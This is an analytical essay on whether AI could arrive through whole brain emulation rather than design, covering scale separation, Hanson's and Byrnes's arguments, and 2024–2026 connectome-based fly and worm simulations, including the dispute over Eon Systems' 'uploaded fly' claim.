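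Coarser models need less computing but more understanding. Simulating individual molecules relies mostly on basic mechanics, which physicists know well, whereas replacing a whole brain region with a software module requires knowing what the region computes. People copying a brain can therefore avoid some of the need for understanding by measuring and computing more, while designers use more understanding so that they can measure and compute less. The two routes are less separate than the argument from complexity implies, because Sandberg and Bostrom's levels cover designed systems too. They call level 1 "classic AI", and Yamakawa's populations of similar neurons would be at about level 3.

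Understanding how a neuron works can greatly reduce the computing needed to simulate it. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of one compartment. Eugene Izhikevich studied the geometry of their solutions and derived a model that takes 13. By his count, it can reproduce 21 features of neural firing, compared with 19 for the original. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) suggests that such abstraction might easily make brain-like computing a hundred times more efficient. But the simpler model leaves out the ion currents themselves, so it is safe to use only if the rest of the brain does not depend on the omitted details.

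### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom call the general form of this condition scale separation. A system has it if large-scale events do not depend on the details of what happens at a much smaller scale. For example, a program that emulates an old computer tracks the bits in memory and ignores the electric currents that represent them. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale too.

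The condition can be written more exactly. Let *x*(*t*) be the complete microscopic state of a brain at time *t*, and let *P*(*x*) be a coarser description of it, such as which neurons are firing and how strong each synapse is. Scale separation holds at that level if there is some rule *F* for which

*P*(*x*(*t* + Δ*t*)) ≈ *F*(*P*(*x*(*t*)))

in every state the brain is likely to be in. Two brains with the same coarse description will then continue to behave in much the same way, whatever their individual molecules are doing. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, because a real brain keeps working despite that noise.

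In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, meaning that a brain can be modelled at one level without simulating everything below it. They accept that emulation would be infeasible otherwise. They thought that a simple model might replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse, or that concentrations might replace individual molecules. They were more doubtful about averaging over groups of neurons, and they cite an experiment that supports this caution, in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed. Researchers can test the assumption by modelling a small piece of brain at several levels and finding where extra detail stops making a difference.

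The level also depends on what the copy is for. To serve as AGI, it needs the normal human range of behaviour and the ability to learn, but it does not have to keep one person's memories or personality. *Everything and More*, an article in the Journal of Philosophy, similarly separates belief from conscious experience. It accepts that a belief may be whatever plays the right part in someone's reasoning and behaviour, in which case a copy of the wiring might have beliefs. It treats this as much less certain for conscious experience, which on some theories depends on biology. If the wiring is enough for beliefs and desires, copying it could produce artificial intelligence without preserving the original person. The article adds that if neurochemistry affects intelligence or personality, it is much less clear how to achieve emulation.

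### Hanson's comparison of cells and brains

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson claims that emulation needs substitutes only for brain cells, while every other approach to AI needs a substitute for the whole brain. His claim about emulation depends on scale separation at the level of the cell. A substitute cell has to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out, but the model can leave out how a cell reproduces or defends itself.

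Emulation also needs scans and fast computers, but Hanson argued that these requirements are easier to meet if cells are simple, because the scans can be coarser and the computers smaller. The comparison then depends on whether the best substitute for a brain cell is simpler than the best substitute for a brain. A brain cannot be simpler than the cells it contains, but a substitute for it could be if intelligence has a simple core that evolution happened to build out of cells that are hard to simplify.

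Hanson bet against that because in the early stages of sight and hearing, which people had already emulated, what the cells do for the brain turned out to be fairly simple, and most cells in other organs do simple jobs for the body. He expected the brain as a whole to be complex because people do such a wide range of tasks. Each task might need only a simple system, but a system that can do them all may have to be complicated. He also thought features such as language, laughter and friendship were mostly useful, so an advanced AI would need something like them. He associated the opposite view, that intelligence is essentially simple, with Yudkowsky, whom he had debated on the subject.

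A reader who had spent a few semesters in a laboratory simulating biological neural networks gave the opposite ranking, saying that people there considered a network easier to model than a single neuron. A network can follow a simple rule, such as Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, while a detailed model of one neuron has to deal with complicated electrochemistry and the wide variation among real neurons.

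This comment does not fully answer Hanson's argument, because a network that follows Hebb's rule is no substitute for a brain, and a detailed model of a neuron may include more than an emulation needs. But it does identify the argument's weak point, which is that nobody knows how much of a cell's chemistry an emulation can safely ignore. Hanson's comparison also assumes a lot of work for the designers of ordinary AI, who don't have to find most of the algorithms themselves if they supply only a learning procedure and training produces the rest. The right comparison is then between modelling cells and designing a system that can learn.

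### Byrnes's doubts about copying without understanding

Byrnes's case for brain-inspired AGI assumes that designers can ignore most biological detail, but Byrnes doubts that people copying a brain can ignore it too. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) argues that reproducing a brain from its parts is extremely hard without already knowing what the parts are for.

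One of his examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that releases the hormone oxytocin. During suckling, these neurons fire together in short bursts every few minutes, and each burst triggers a release of milk. This behaviour is easy to describe, but Gareth Leng and other researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the neurons, even though the cells are unusually accessible and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do. In the successful model, published in 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and other signalling molecules from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. These molecules then spread through the surrounding fluid instead of crossing synapses, so a wiring diagram would not have shown this signalling.

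A neuron's behaviour may also depend on what happened hours earlier. Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within minutes or several days later. Byrnes cites a study that found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, where an unfamiliar taste starts two chemical processes that end about three and eight hours later. Someone who measured these neurons assuming that only the last few seconds mattered might get data that made no sense. An emulation could do without this aversion, but Byrnes suspects that something similar makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday, which would matter a good deal to an emulated scientist.

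He also describes a structure in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite. He uses cases like this to challenge Hanson directly. Suppose copying requires separate models of *N* kinds of low-level component, while understanding the brain requires an account of *M* functional parts. Supporters of copying tend to assume *N* is much smaller than *M*. Byrnes thinks the two may be about equal. He puts *M* at no more than the low thousands, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain's algorithms and build everything else in the body.

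The gene count cannot settle the comparison, because the same genes also specify the low-level components and so limit *N* too. The examples are better evidence, because they show that important mechanisms can turn up where modellers would not think to look, although eight selected cases cannot show how common such mechanisms are. The oxytocin neurons also give some support to copying, since researchers did eventually build a bottom-up model that worked.

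Byrnes says he would like to be wrong, because if people could run a copy of a kind and clever person without understanding it, nobody would know how to alter it into something more dangerous. If they built the emulation by understanding the brain, others could use the same knowledge to enlarge the cortex or replace the human motives. He guesses that if the results became public, other brain-like AGI would follow uploads within a couple of years.

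If Byrnes is right, the argument from complexity is much weaker. People who had learned enough to make an emulation would also know enough to design a brain-like system, so the design-limit premise would be about to fail by the time the copying premise could hold. Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree, since they expect that a high-level understanding of the brain could probably be used to produce AI. Both sides also want a human connectome as the first step.

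### Learning the rules for cells from data

Copying might avoid the problem Byrnes describes if software could learn how cells behave. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this. They say detailed images of brain tissue have so far revealed little about the numbers a simulation needs, such as the strength of each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom singled out the same problem eighteen years earlier.

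They plan to measure how neurons and synapses respond to light, drugs or genetic changes, and to image the structure and molecules of the same tissue. A machine-learning system would train on the paired measurements and images until it could estimate a cell's properties, and the uncertainty in each estimate, from images alone. Researchers could then apply it to tissue whose activity nobody had recorded. The training data would have to cover hundreds of types and states of synapses and cells, but not every circuit in the brain.

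Some evidence suggests that this could work. In certain kinds of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in how strongly the receiving neuron responds. However, no existing dataset is rich enough to train the whole system. Kording and colleagues suggest testing the method first on the retina, because its inputs, outputs and cell types are well known. They accept that the programme fails if the method does not work there.

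This approach would replace understanding of the parts with learning, much as training has replaced a lot of programming in AI. Some of Byrnes's difficulties would remain. Preserved tissue records a single moment, and it may not show what a neuron was doing hours earlier or which chemical signals were affecting it. Counting the molecules at a synapse does not show how well they work. Small errors in billions of estimates could also add up. Artificial networks usually still work when engineers round off their connection strengths, but nobody knows whether brains are as tolerant of small errors.

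Kording and colleagues also worry that, without knowing how the real circuit works, researchers may be unable to tell whether a model's errors come from a missing measurement, the wrong kind of model or too little detail. Finding mistakes may therefore require some of the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Turing's Wager

Another possible shortcut ignores the cells altogether. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested recording everything a mouse sees and does in a laboratory full of sensors, then training an artificial network until it behaves like the mouse. By the definition used here, the network would be a learned system rather than an emulation, because it would not copy the brain's structure. This approach would still require inferring what a brain does from the outside, which some researchers think would take impossibly long.

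Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, attribute to Alan Turing an argument that the brain's calculations are very hard to work out from observation. In 1950, Turing described a short program he had written for the computer at the University of Manchester. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to untried numbers, and implied that even a thousand years might not be enough. Thwaites and colleagues conclude that working out the brain's calculations must take longer still, because they are far more complicated. They accept that scientists can now measure activity inside the brain and use supercomputers to test possible equations. But they think there are too many candidates for this to help much, and they recommend modelling particular processes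 or looking for basic principles first.

Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, found no such argument in Turing's work. Turing was replying to people who said that humans cannot be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. His program followed definite rules that an observer could not discover, so failing to find rules does not prove there are none. He drew no conclusion about how long it would take to model a brain.

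Copeland and Proudfoot also show that the argument is invalid, whoever made it. They suggest that Turing's program imitated a cipher machine, perhaps a version of the German machine that British codebreakers called Tunny. Tunny disguised a message by adding digits generated by rotating wheels, and its designers wanted its workings to be as hard to infer as possible. A more complicated system could be easier to work out if nobody had designed it to keep secrets.

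The Tunny example also shows why counting candidates proves little. The ten-wheel version that Copeland and Proudfoot describe has 403 pins, each with two possible positions, so it has 2⁴⁰³, or about 10¹²¹, different settings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet anyone who could open the machine would just read off the 403 positions.

An emulation relies on opening the machine in this way, so Turing's program is not evidence against emulation. But reading the pins is useful only to someone who knows how the wheels combine to produce the digits. For a brain, the equivalent knowledge is the rules its cells follow, and a scan does not supply those rules.

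### When complexity makes copying harder

Some of the brain's complexity is in the chemistry of its cells, which complicates both copying and design. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that about 200 chemicals help change the strength of synapses, although many may be backups for a few basic functions. Scientists also knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons respond, and were still discovering new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a model would probably have to include their effects, since they influence mood, learning and perception. They estimated that adding small molecules to an electrophysiological model multiplies the storage needed by 100 and the computing by 1,000. The scan would also have to capture more chemistry.

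Under the earlier condition, emulation has the advantage when *d* < *m* ≤ *c*, where *m* is the minimum complexity for general intelligence, *d* is the most complexity people can design, and *c* is the most they can copy. If chemistry is essential to intelligence, it would raise *m*, making it more likely to exceed *c* as well as *d*. Evidence that neurons are more complicated than expected therefore favours emulation only if there is also reason to think that scanning and modelling can capture the extra complexity.

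The chemistry might instead matter only because brains are made of cells. A copy would have to include it, since the rest of the brain depends on it, but an engineer could get the same useful result more simply. Copying would then be harder, and *m* would stay the same. Sandberg gave reasons to expect some of this. Biology can use only what cells can build from the inside, using the energy their metabolism provides. Adding a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the computer can work on the numbers much more directly. He expected AI designed from scratch to use quite different processes from the brain's. In a footnote, he wrote that emulation makes sense if people cannot achieve AI another way, or if they want to copy particular brains for their own sake.

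Emulation looks best if cells are simple and the brain's complexity is mostly in how they connect. A scan can record intricate wiring without anyone knowing what the wiring does, and simple cell models would be enough to run it. But much of an adult's wiring reflects what the person has learned, and an artificial system can do its own learning. Copying would save designers the most work if general intelligence depended on innate wiring that they could not discover even with a long search and many working brains to study.

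## What brain simulations have reproduced so far

If simple models of cells are enough, a computer model with the real wiring of an animal's brain should begin to behave like that animal. Researchers could not test this on an animal with a complicated brain until the 2020s, when they completed the first connectomes of adult flies. The largest earlier simulations used wiring generated from statistics, so they mainly tested what computers could handle.

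### Cat-sized networks and the Human Brain Project

In November 2009, an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and it ran hundreds of times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Each neuron was modelled as a single point with a simple rule for when to fire. The team measured how speed and memory use changed with network size, and watched activity spread through the network after a stimulus. The network had no body and did not reproduce any cat behaviour.

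Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and accused the team of deceiving the public. He objected that the model neurons lacked the branches and ion channels of real ones, and he rated the network far below an ant's brain in complexity. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons, so he was clearly judging complexity by something other than the number of neurons.

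In 2015, the Blue Brain Project published a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The neurons had realistic shapes and electrical properties and came in 207 types. The researchers had measured only a small sample of the cells and connections, so they used an algorithm to fill in the rest from rules drawn from that sample. The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental results without special tuning, including a change from synchronised to irregular activity when calcium levels changed. But it had no senses, body or ability to learn, so it could not show whether this detail would lead to behaviour.

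Markram said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013, partly to pursue that goal. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and its leaders later moved it away from simulating a whole brain. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. The project produced brain atlases, computing services for researchers and models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but it did not produce a working simulation of a whole human brain.

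Large simulations still need a lot of computing time. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reports that simulating ten seconds of activity in one human hemisphere takes around 200 core-hours, even though the model has only millions of neurons. Simulating ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of one area of rat cortex takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors.

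### The worm

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, which ought to be the easiest animal to copy. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of them in 1986. The map does not give the strength of the synapses, or reliably show which ones excite and which inhibit. Most of the worm's neurons also signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of pulses, and many release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. When researchers stimulated the neurons one at a time, the signals often spread differently than the wiring suggested.

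A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a simulation of the whole worm since 2011. In 2014, one of its members used a simplified version of the worm's wiring to control a wheeled Lego robot, which drove forwards and backed away from obstacles. The programmer had decided how the robot's sensors would stimulate the neurons and how signals meant for muscles would turn the wheels, though some press reports described the robot as an uploaded worm.

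BAAIWorm, published in 2024, is much more detailed. It models 136 of the neurons, with realistic electrical properties, in a simulated body surrounded by fluid. Its developers adjusted the connection strengths until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings. The simulated worm then moved in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. This is progress, but the fitting makes it hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the wiring. More recordings would help, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have recorded only about half the neurons at once, even in this tiny animal.

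### Two models of the fly's brain

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Checking the computer's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a very simple model of the whole brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

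*τ*ₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*,

*τ*ₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from other neurons. The constants *τ*ₘ and *τ*ₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds, so the input fades faster than the voltage returns to rest. If *v* rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each pulse from another neuron changes *g* by

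Δ*g* = ±*n* × 0.275 millivolts,

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons. The sign depends on whether the sending neuron's chemical messenger excites or inhibits. Solving the equations shows that the voltage rises by at most about 16 percent of Δ*g*, so around 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu's team fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team chose it so that tasting sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and that the results held when the number was changed by 30 percent. Shiu's team then used the model to predict which neurons drive feeding and which drive cleaning the antennae. Experiments on live flies confirmed most of the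 predictions.

This is good evidence for the copying premise, because the model contained no information about what most of those neurons were for. But the model reproduced only part of what a brain does. It had no body and could not learn, and its neurons fired only when stimulated.

Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It includes 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. The researchers took the wiring from the connectome and trained the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion in videos. Its activity then matched recordings from dozens of experiments on flies.

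Training worked here because the researchers already knew what this part of the brain does. Kording and colleagues warn that properties found this way depend on the chosen task and may need refitting for another. For most of a human brain, nobody could specify the right task so precisely. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the model repeats a standard circuit based on many examples in the connectome, so it is not a copy of one fly's visual system.

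### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon explained the system a few days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

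Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Virtual sugar or dust activated the appropriate sensory neurons. The computer ran the brain for 15 milliseconds, read the activity of a few neurons and converted it into commands for the body. It then ran the body for 15 milliseconds and updated the senses. Most of the chosen neurons were descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. One type set the forward speed, for instance, and two others controlled steering.

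Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, rather than the brain model, worked out how to move the legs. Eon compared the model's descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which allow someone to predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The company used only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. It also added Lappalainen's visual model, but called the resulting activity "decorative" because it hardly affected behaviour. The simulation largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones. Eon accepted that the work did not prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

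*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that this careful account contradicted the headline. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Eon's model contained none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

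Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him calling this advice "unheeded" and reports that Robin Hanson, another adviser to the company, reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth wrote that the main thing missing was a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically. He expected the catalogue to take many years, possibly decades.

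The Verge reached a similar verdict in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but the reporter, who had studied animal behaviour, could not work out what the figure meant, and Eon had published no scientific paper explaining it. Andregg still called the result "a real uploaded animal". But Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed in an interview for The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was not a full copy of a fly. He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

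Eon's system is useful for joining brain and body models, but it adds little evidence for the copying premise. Shiu's earlier model had already activated the neurons for feeding and grooming, and most of what the video added came from the body's controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a proper test would compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, including when the fly is not doing a task. For example, researchers could check whether the model has a working version of the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing.

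### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded to Eon within weeks. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They left the worm network unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train artificial networks between it and the body to imitate how real flies walk. The simulated fly walked realistically, even though the worm network was modelled on an animal without legs.

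The deliberately absurd pairing showed that lifelike movement does not prove that the "brain" is correct, because the trained parts around it may be mainly responsible for the movement. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that Eon might also have produced a walking fly with a random network in place of the connectome.

Brunton's team expected a random network to work as well as the worm's, but did not test one. Reviewers for the journal eLife wanted that test. One pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might contain a real rhythm that the trained model used to drive the legs. Another asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly connectome and not known from the start that something was wrong.

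A shuffled network, in which researchers scramble the connections but keep the same neurons, body and training, is the most useful control for this problem. If the simulated fly behaves just as well, the particular wiring was not responsible for its behaviour. If it does worse, the wiring contributed something, though the test does not show exactly what.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, included several such controls. They described the state of each neuron with 32 numbers and updated it by the rule

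*h*ᵥ(*t* + 1) = *f*( Σᵤ *W*ᵥᵤ *h*ᵤ(*t*), *η*ᵥ ),

where *h*ᵥ is the state of neuron *v*. The weights *W* come from the connectome and stay fixed. Training determines the function *f*, which all the neurons share, and the numbers *η*ᵥ, which describe the properties of each neuron. The researchers first trained the network to copy an existing walking controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They did the same with a rewired connectome in which every neuron kept its number of connections, with a completely random network, and with an ordinary artificial network that had more trainable numbers.

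| Controller | Heading error when walking straight | Heading error in the sharpest turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network | 11.3° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.2° | 13.9° |

The fly's wiring helped, and it also sped up the imitation stage. But training can hide mistakes in a copy. Jin and colleagues treated the chemical messenger glutamate as exciting other neurons, while other recent fly models treat it as inhibiting them. At least one of these choices must be wrong for many neurons, but the trained network still walked. The result therefore supports using a connectome as a starting structure for a learned system more than it supports copying a brain without training.

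### Brain and nerve cord together

By late 2026, researchers could run untrained models of almost all of a fly's central nervous system, because two connectomes covered both the brain and the nerve cord. One, called BANC (Brain and Nerve Cord), came from a female, and the other came from a male. *A connectomics milestone* (2026), by Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain of Google Research, describes the male connectome, which took a decade of work with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. It has about 166,700 neurons, more than any earlier connectome, and about 125 million synapses.

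People soon posted videos of the male connectome apparently playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a complete loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber player had been trained on a single track and made little use of visual input. Some others relied on a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, much as the digital sphinx did.

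Minnick and colleagues built a model of the female's nervous system without any training. It had 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and used Shiu's equations and his value for synapse strength. Before putting the model in a body, they tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed, and these generally supplied at least 2 percent of the input to the neuron they were supposed to activate.

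Some of the failures had identifiable causes. The simulated giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, did not activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, the two cells connect partly through electrical contacts called gap junctions, which the connectome does not record. When the researchers added a connection on each side by hand, the pathway worked.

Odours also activated too many of the model's Kenyon cells, which help a fly learn about smells. An odour activated 68 percent of them, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value brought the model's figure close to normal.

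These repairs are encouraging for copying because each was small and local. But the researchers knew how many Kenyon cells should respond and that the giant fibre should trigger a jump. In a brain region whose function nobody knew, a similar error could go unnoticed, or researchers might notice it and not know what to change. Byrnes raised this problem with copying a brain without understanding it.

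Minnick and colleagues then put their network in the NeuroMechFly body and let it search for smells behind walls. It reached 95 percent of the 32 sources, but only 18 percent with shuffled wiring. When they replayed the leg commands from successful runs with the senses switched off and a slightly different starting direction, the fly reached 2 percent. They concluded that navigation needs both the measured wiring and feedback from the senses.

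The wiring accounted for only part of the navigation. The researchers had written a rule that turned the fly based on which side the smell was stronger. The network contributed a single number to this rule, the valence, which compared the activity of neurons that promote approach with that of neurons that promote avoidance. The valence was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring.

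Mauricio Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt this experiment in *The cyborg fly* (2026). The table gives the average number of smell sources reached, out of 32. "Mushroom body disabled" means he or the original team removed the brain structure that supplies the valence.

| Condition | Original experiment | Rebuilt experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
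| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, smell rule switched off | not tested | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

The real wiring did no better than a random walk without the rule, but even a scrambled or damaged network navigated well once it had the rule and a fixed valence. Muñoz Arias concluded that the wiring had supplied the sign and size of one number, and that the rule had produced the navigation. The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, so it was not an exact replication. But Minnick and colleagues had found much the same thing in a smaller test, where fixing the valence restored performance in both damaged and shuffled networks. They also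 acknowledged that their experiments did not show that the connectome computed which way to turn. A shuffled control can therefore still be misleading if the network's entire output is reduced to one number.

### What the wiring produced by itself

Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female connectomes in simulated bodies, with Shiu's equations and fixed links from motor neurons to muscles. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend the proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the wiring activated muscles that resisted the push, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. In the male, an object that appeared to rush towards the fly activated its escape neurons.

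Neither simulated fly could stand or coordinate its six legs well enough to walk. In the air, both tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the connectomes could steer, to get them walking and flying properly. Sugar on the feet also didn't make them extend the proboscis, though it does in living flies.

This division is consistent with The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, which describes the fly's nervous system as many local circuits that work together. The models reproduced some of the local circuits but not how those circuits work together. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may be poor measures of connection strength, that the gap junctions and chemical signals missing from the models may matter, or that the simulated bodies may move too differently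 from real ones.

The best neuron model is also uncertain. Simulated nerve cord circuits almost never produced a stepping rhythm when their neurons fired separate pulses, but they did when a simpler model represented each neuron by its average firing rate. Adding detail to one part of a model does not necessarily make the whole more realistic if other parts are wrong.

Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections in several ways to see which features of the wiring mattered. Swapping neurons' partners throughout the nervous system silenced the feeding response, but swapping them only among neurons of the same type left it working. Keeping every connection but redistributing the synapse counts nearly silenced it. Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but not on exactly which individual neurons connect. The leg reflex weakened in most tests even when partners were swapped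 only within a cell type.

He usually compared the real network with five shuffled ones at each level. If shuffling made no difference, the real network would still have the highest or lowest of the six results a third of the time by chance. He therefore relied most on results that agreed across several kinds of shuffling and in both flies.

The two flies often differed. For example, the female did not respond to approaching objects, but much of her left visual system is incomplete in the data. Results also differed between models of the same animal. Muñoz Arias found that the female's response to sugar was about half as strong as in the original FlyWire model. Minnick and colleagues, who used a different version of the synapse list, measured about 2 pulses a second from the motor neuron, compared with over 90 in the original. A copy can therefore include almost every neuron and still be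 unreliable about how strongly they affect each other.

### From a fly to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field needs standard ways to judge models like these. They compare the inside of a model with a real brain on seven scales:

- how accurate its connections are
- how much of the brain it includes
- how many types of cell it distinguishes
- how its connections change with experience
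- how detailed its neurons are
- how it represents neuromodulators
- how finely it divides time

They use these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that can count as an emulation. A model that meets this minimum may still not be faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare the model's predictions with a real animal, including its behaviour and its responses when someone switches particular neurons on or off. They also rate a model's outputs, for example by whether it can cope with unfamiliar situations and learn over seconds, days or years.

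The 2026 fly models do well on connections and on the share of neurons included, but badly on most of the other scales, because they treat each neuron as a single point and leave out neuromodulators. Their connections also stay fixed unless researchers add a learning rule.

Minnick and colleagues did add a learning rule. It weakened certain synapses from active Kenyon cells whenever the simulated fly received a punishment signal, as happens in real flies. After training with a smell and punishment, none of 20 simulated flies approached the smell. But in the original network, punishment without the smell had the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were active all the time. The flies learned to connect the smell with the punishment only after the researchers corrected the overactive synapses.

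Mapping a mammal's brain is a much larger job. The male fly has about 550 times as many neurons as the worm, and a human has about 500,000 times as many as the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In the human sample of similar size, people had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole.

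The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost about $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes), although new compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

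Recording living brains may be even harder than imaging preserved tissue, which researchers can slice and image in many pieces at once. They have to record a living brain while it works, without overheating or damaging it. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or around 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then applying that knowledge to maps of larger brains.

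One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that individual neurons matter less in larger brains, so mistakes in modelling particular cells should do less harm. Another replied that this works only if the mistakes are independent. A tiny dose of LSD dramatically changes a person's experience by affecting one kind of signalling across the whole brain, and a model that left out one kind of chemical signal could have a similarly widespread error.

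The fly models give some support to both sides. When Minnick and colleagues removed 20 percent of the neurons at random, the simulated fly still reached 2.5 of 3 smell sources on average, but it reached none when they removed only the 1 percent with the most synapses.

### Size, wiring and missing information

None of these models is generally intelligent, and a perfect copy of a fly would not be either, so the models provide no estimate of *m*, the minimum complexity for general intelligence. They are more informative about *c*, the most complexity people can reach by copying, and about which kind of complexity matters.

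Size alone has achieved very little. IBM's network had more than 10,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's, but Shiu's model made correct predictions about feeding because its connections came from a real brain. Spaun's abilities came from the functions its designers built in, rather than from its size.

Shuffling a connectome keeps the number of neurons and synapses the same and probably makes its description longer, because the connections become more random. Yet the shuffled version loses many of the original's abilities, so a longer description does not help by itself. This is evidence that a scan can capture some of a brain's useful organisation.

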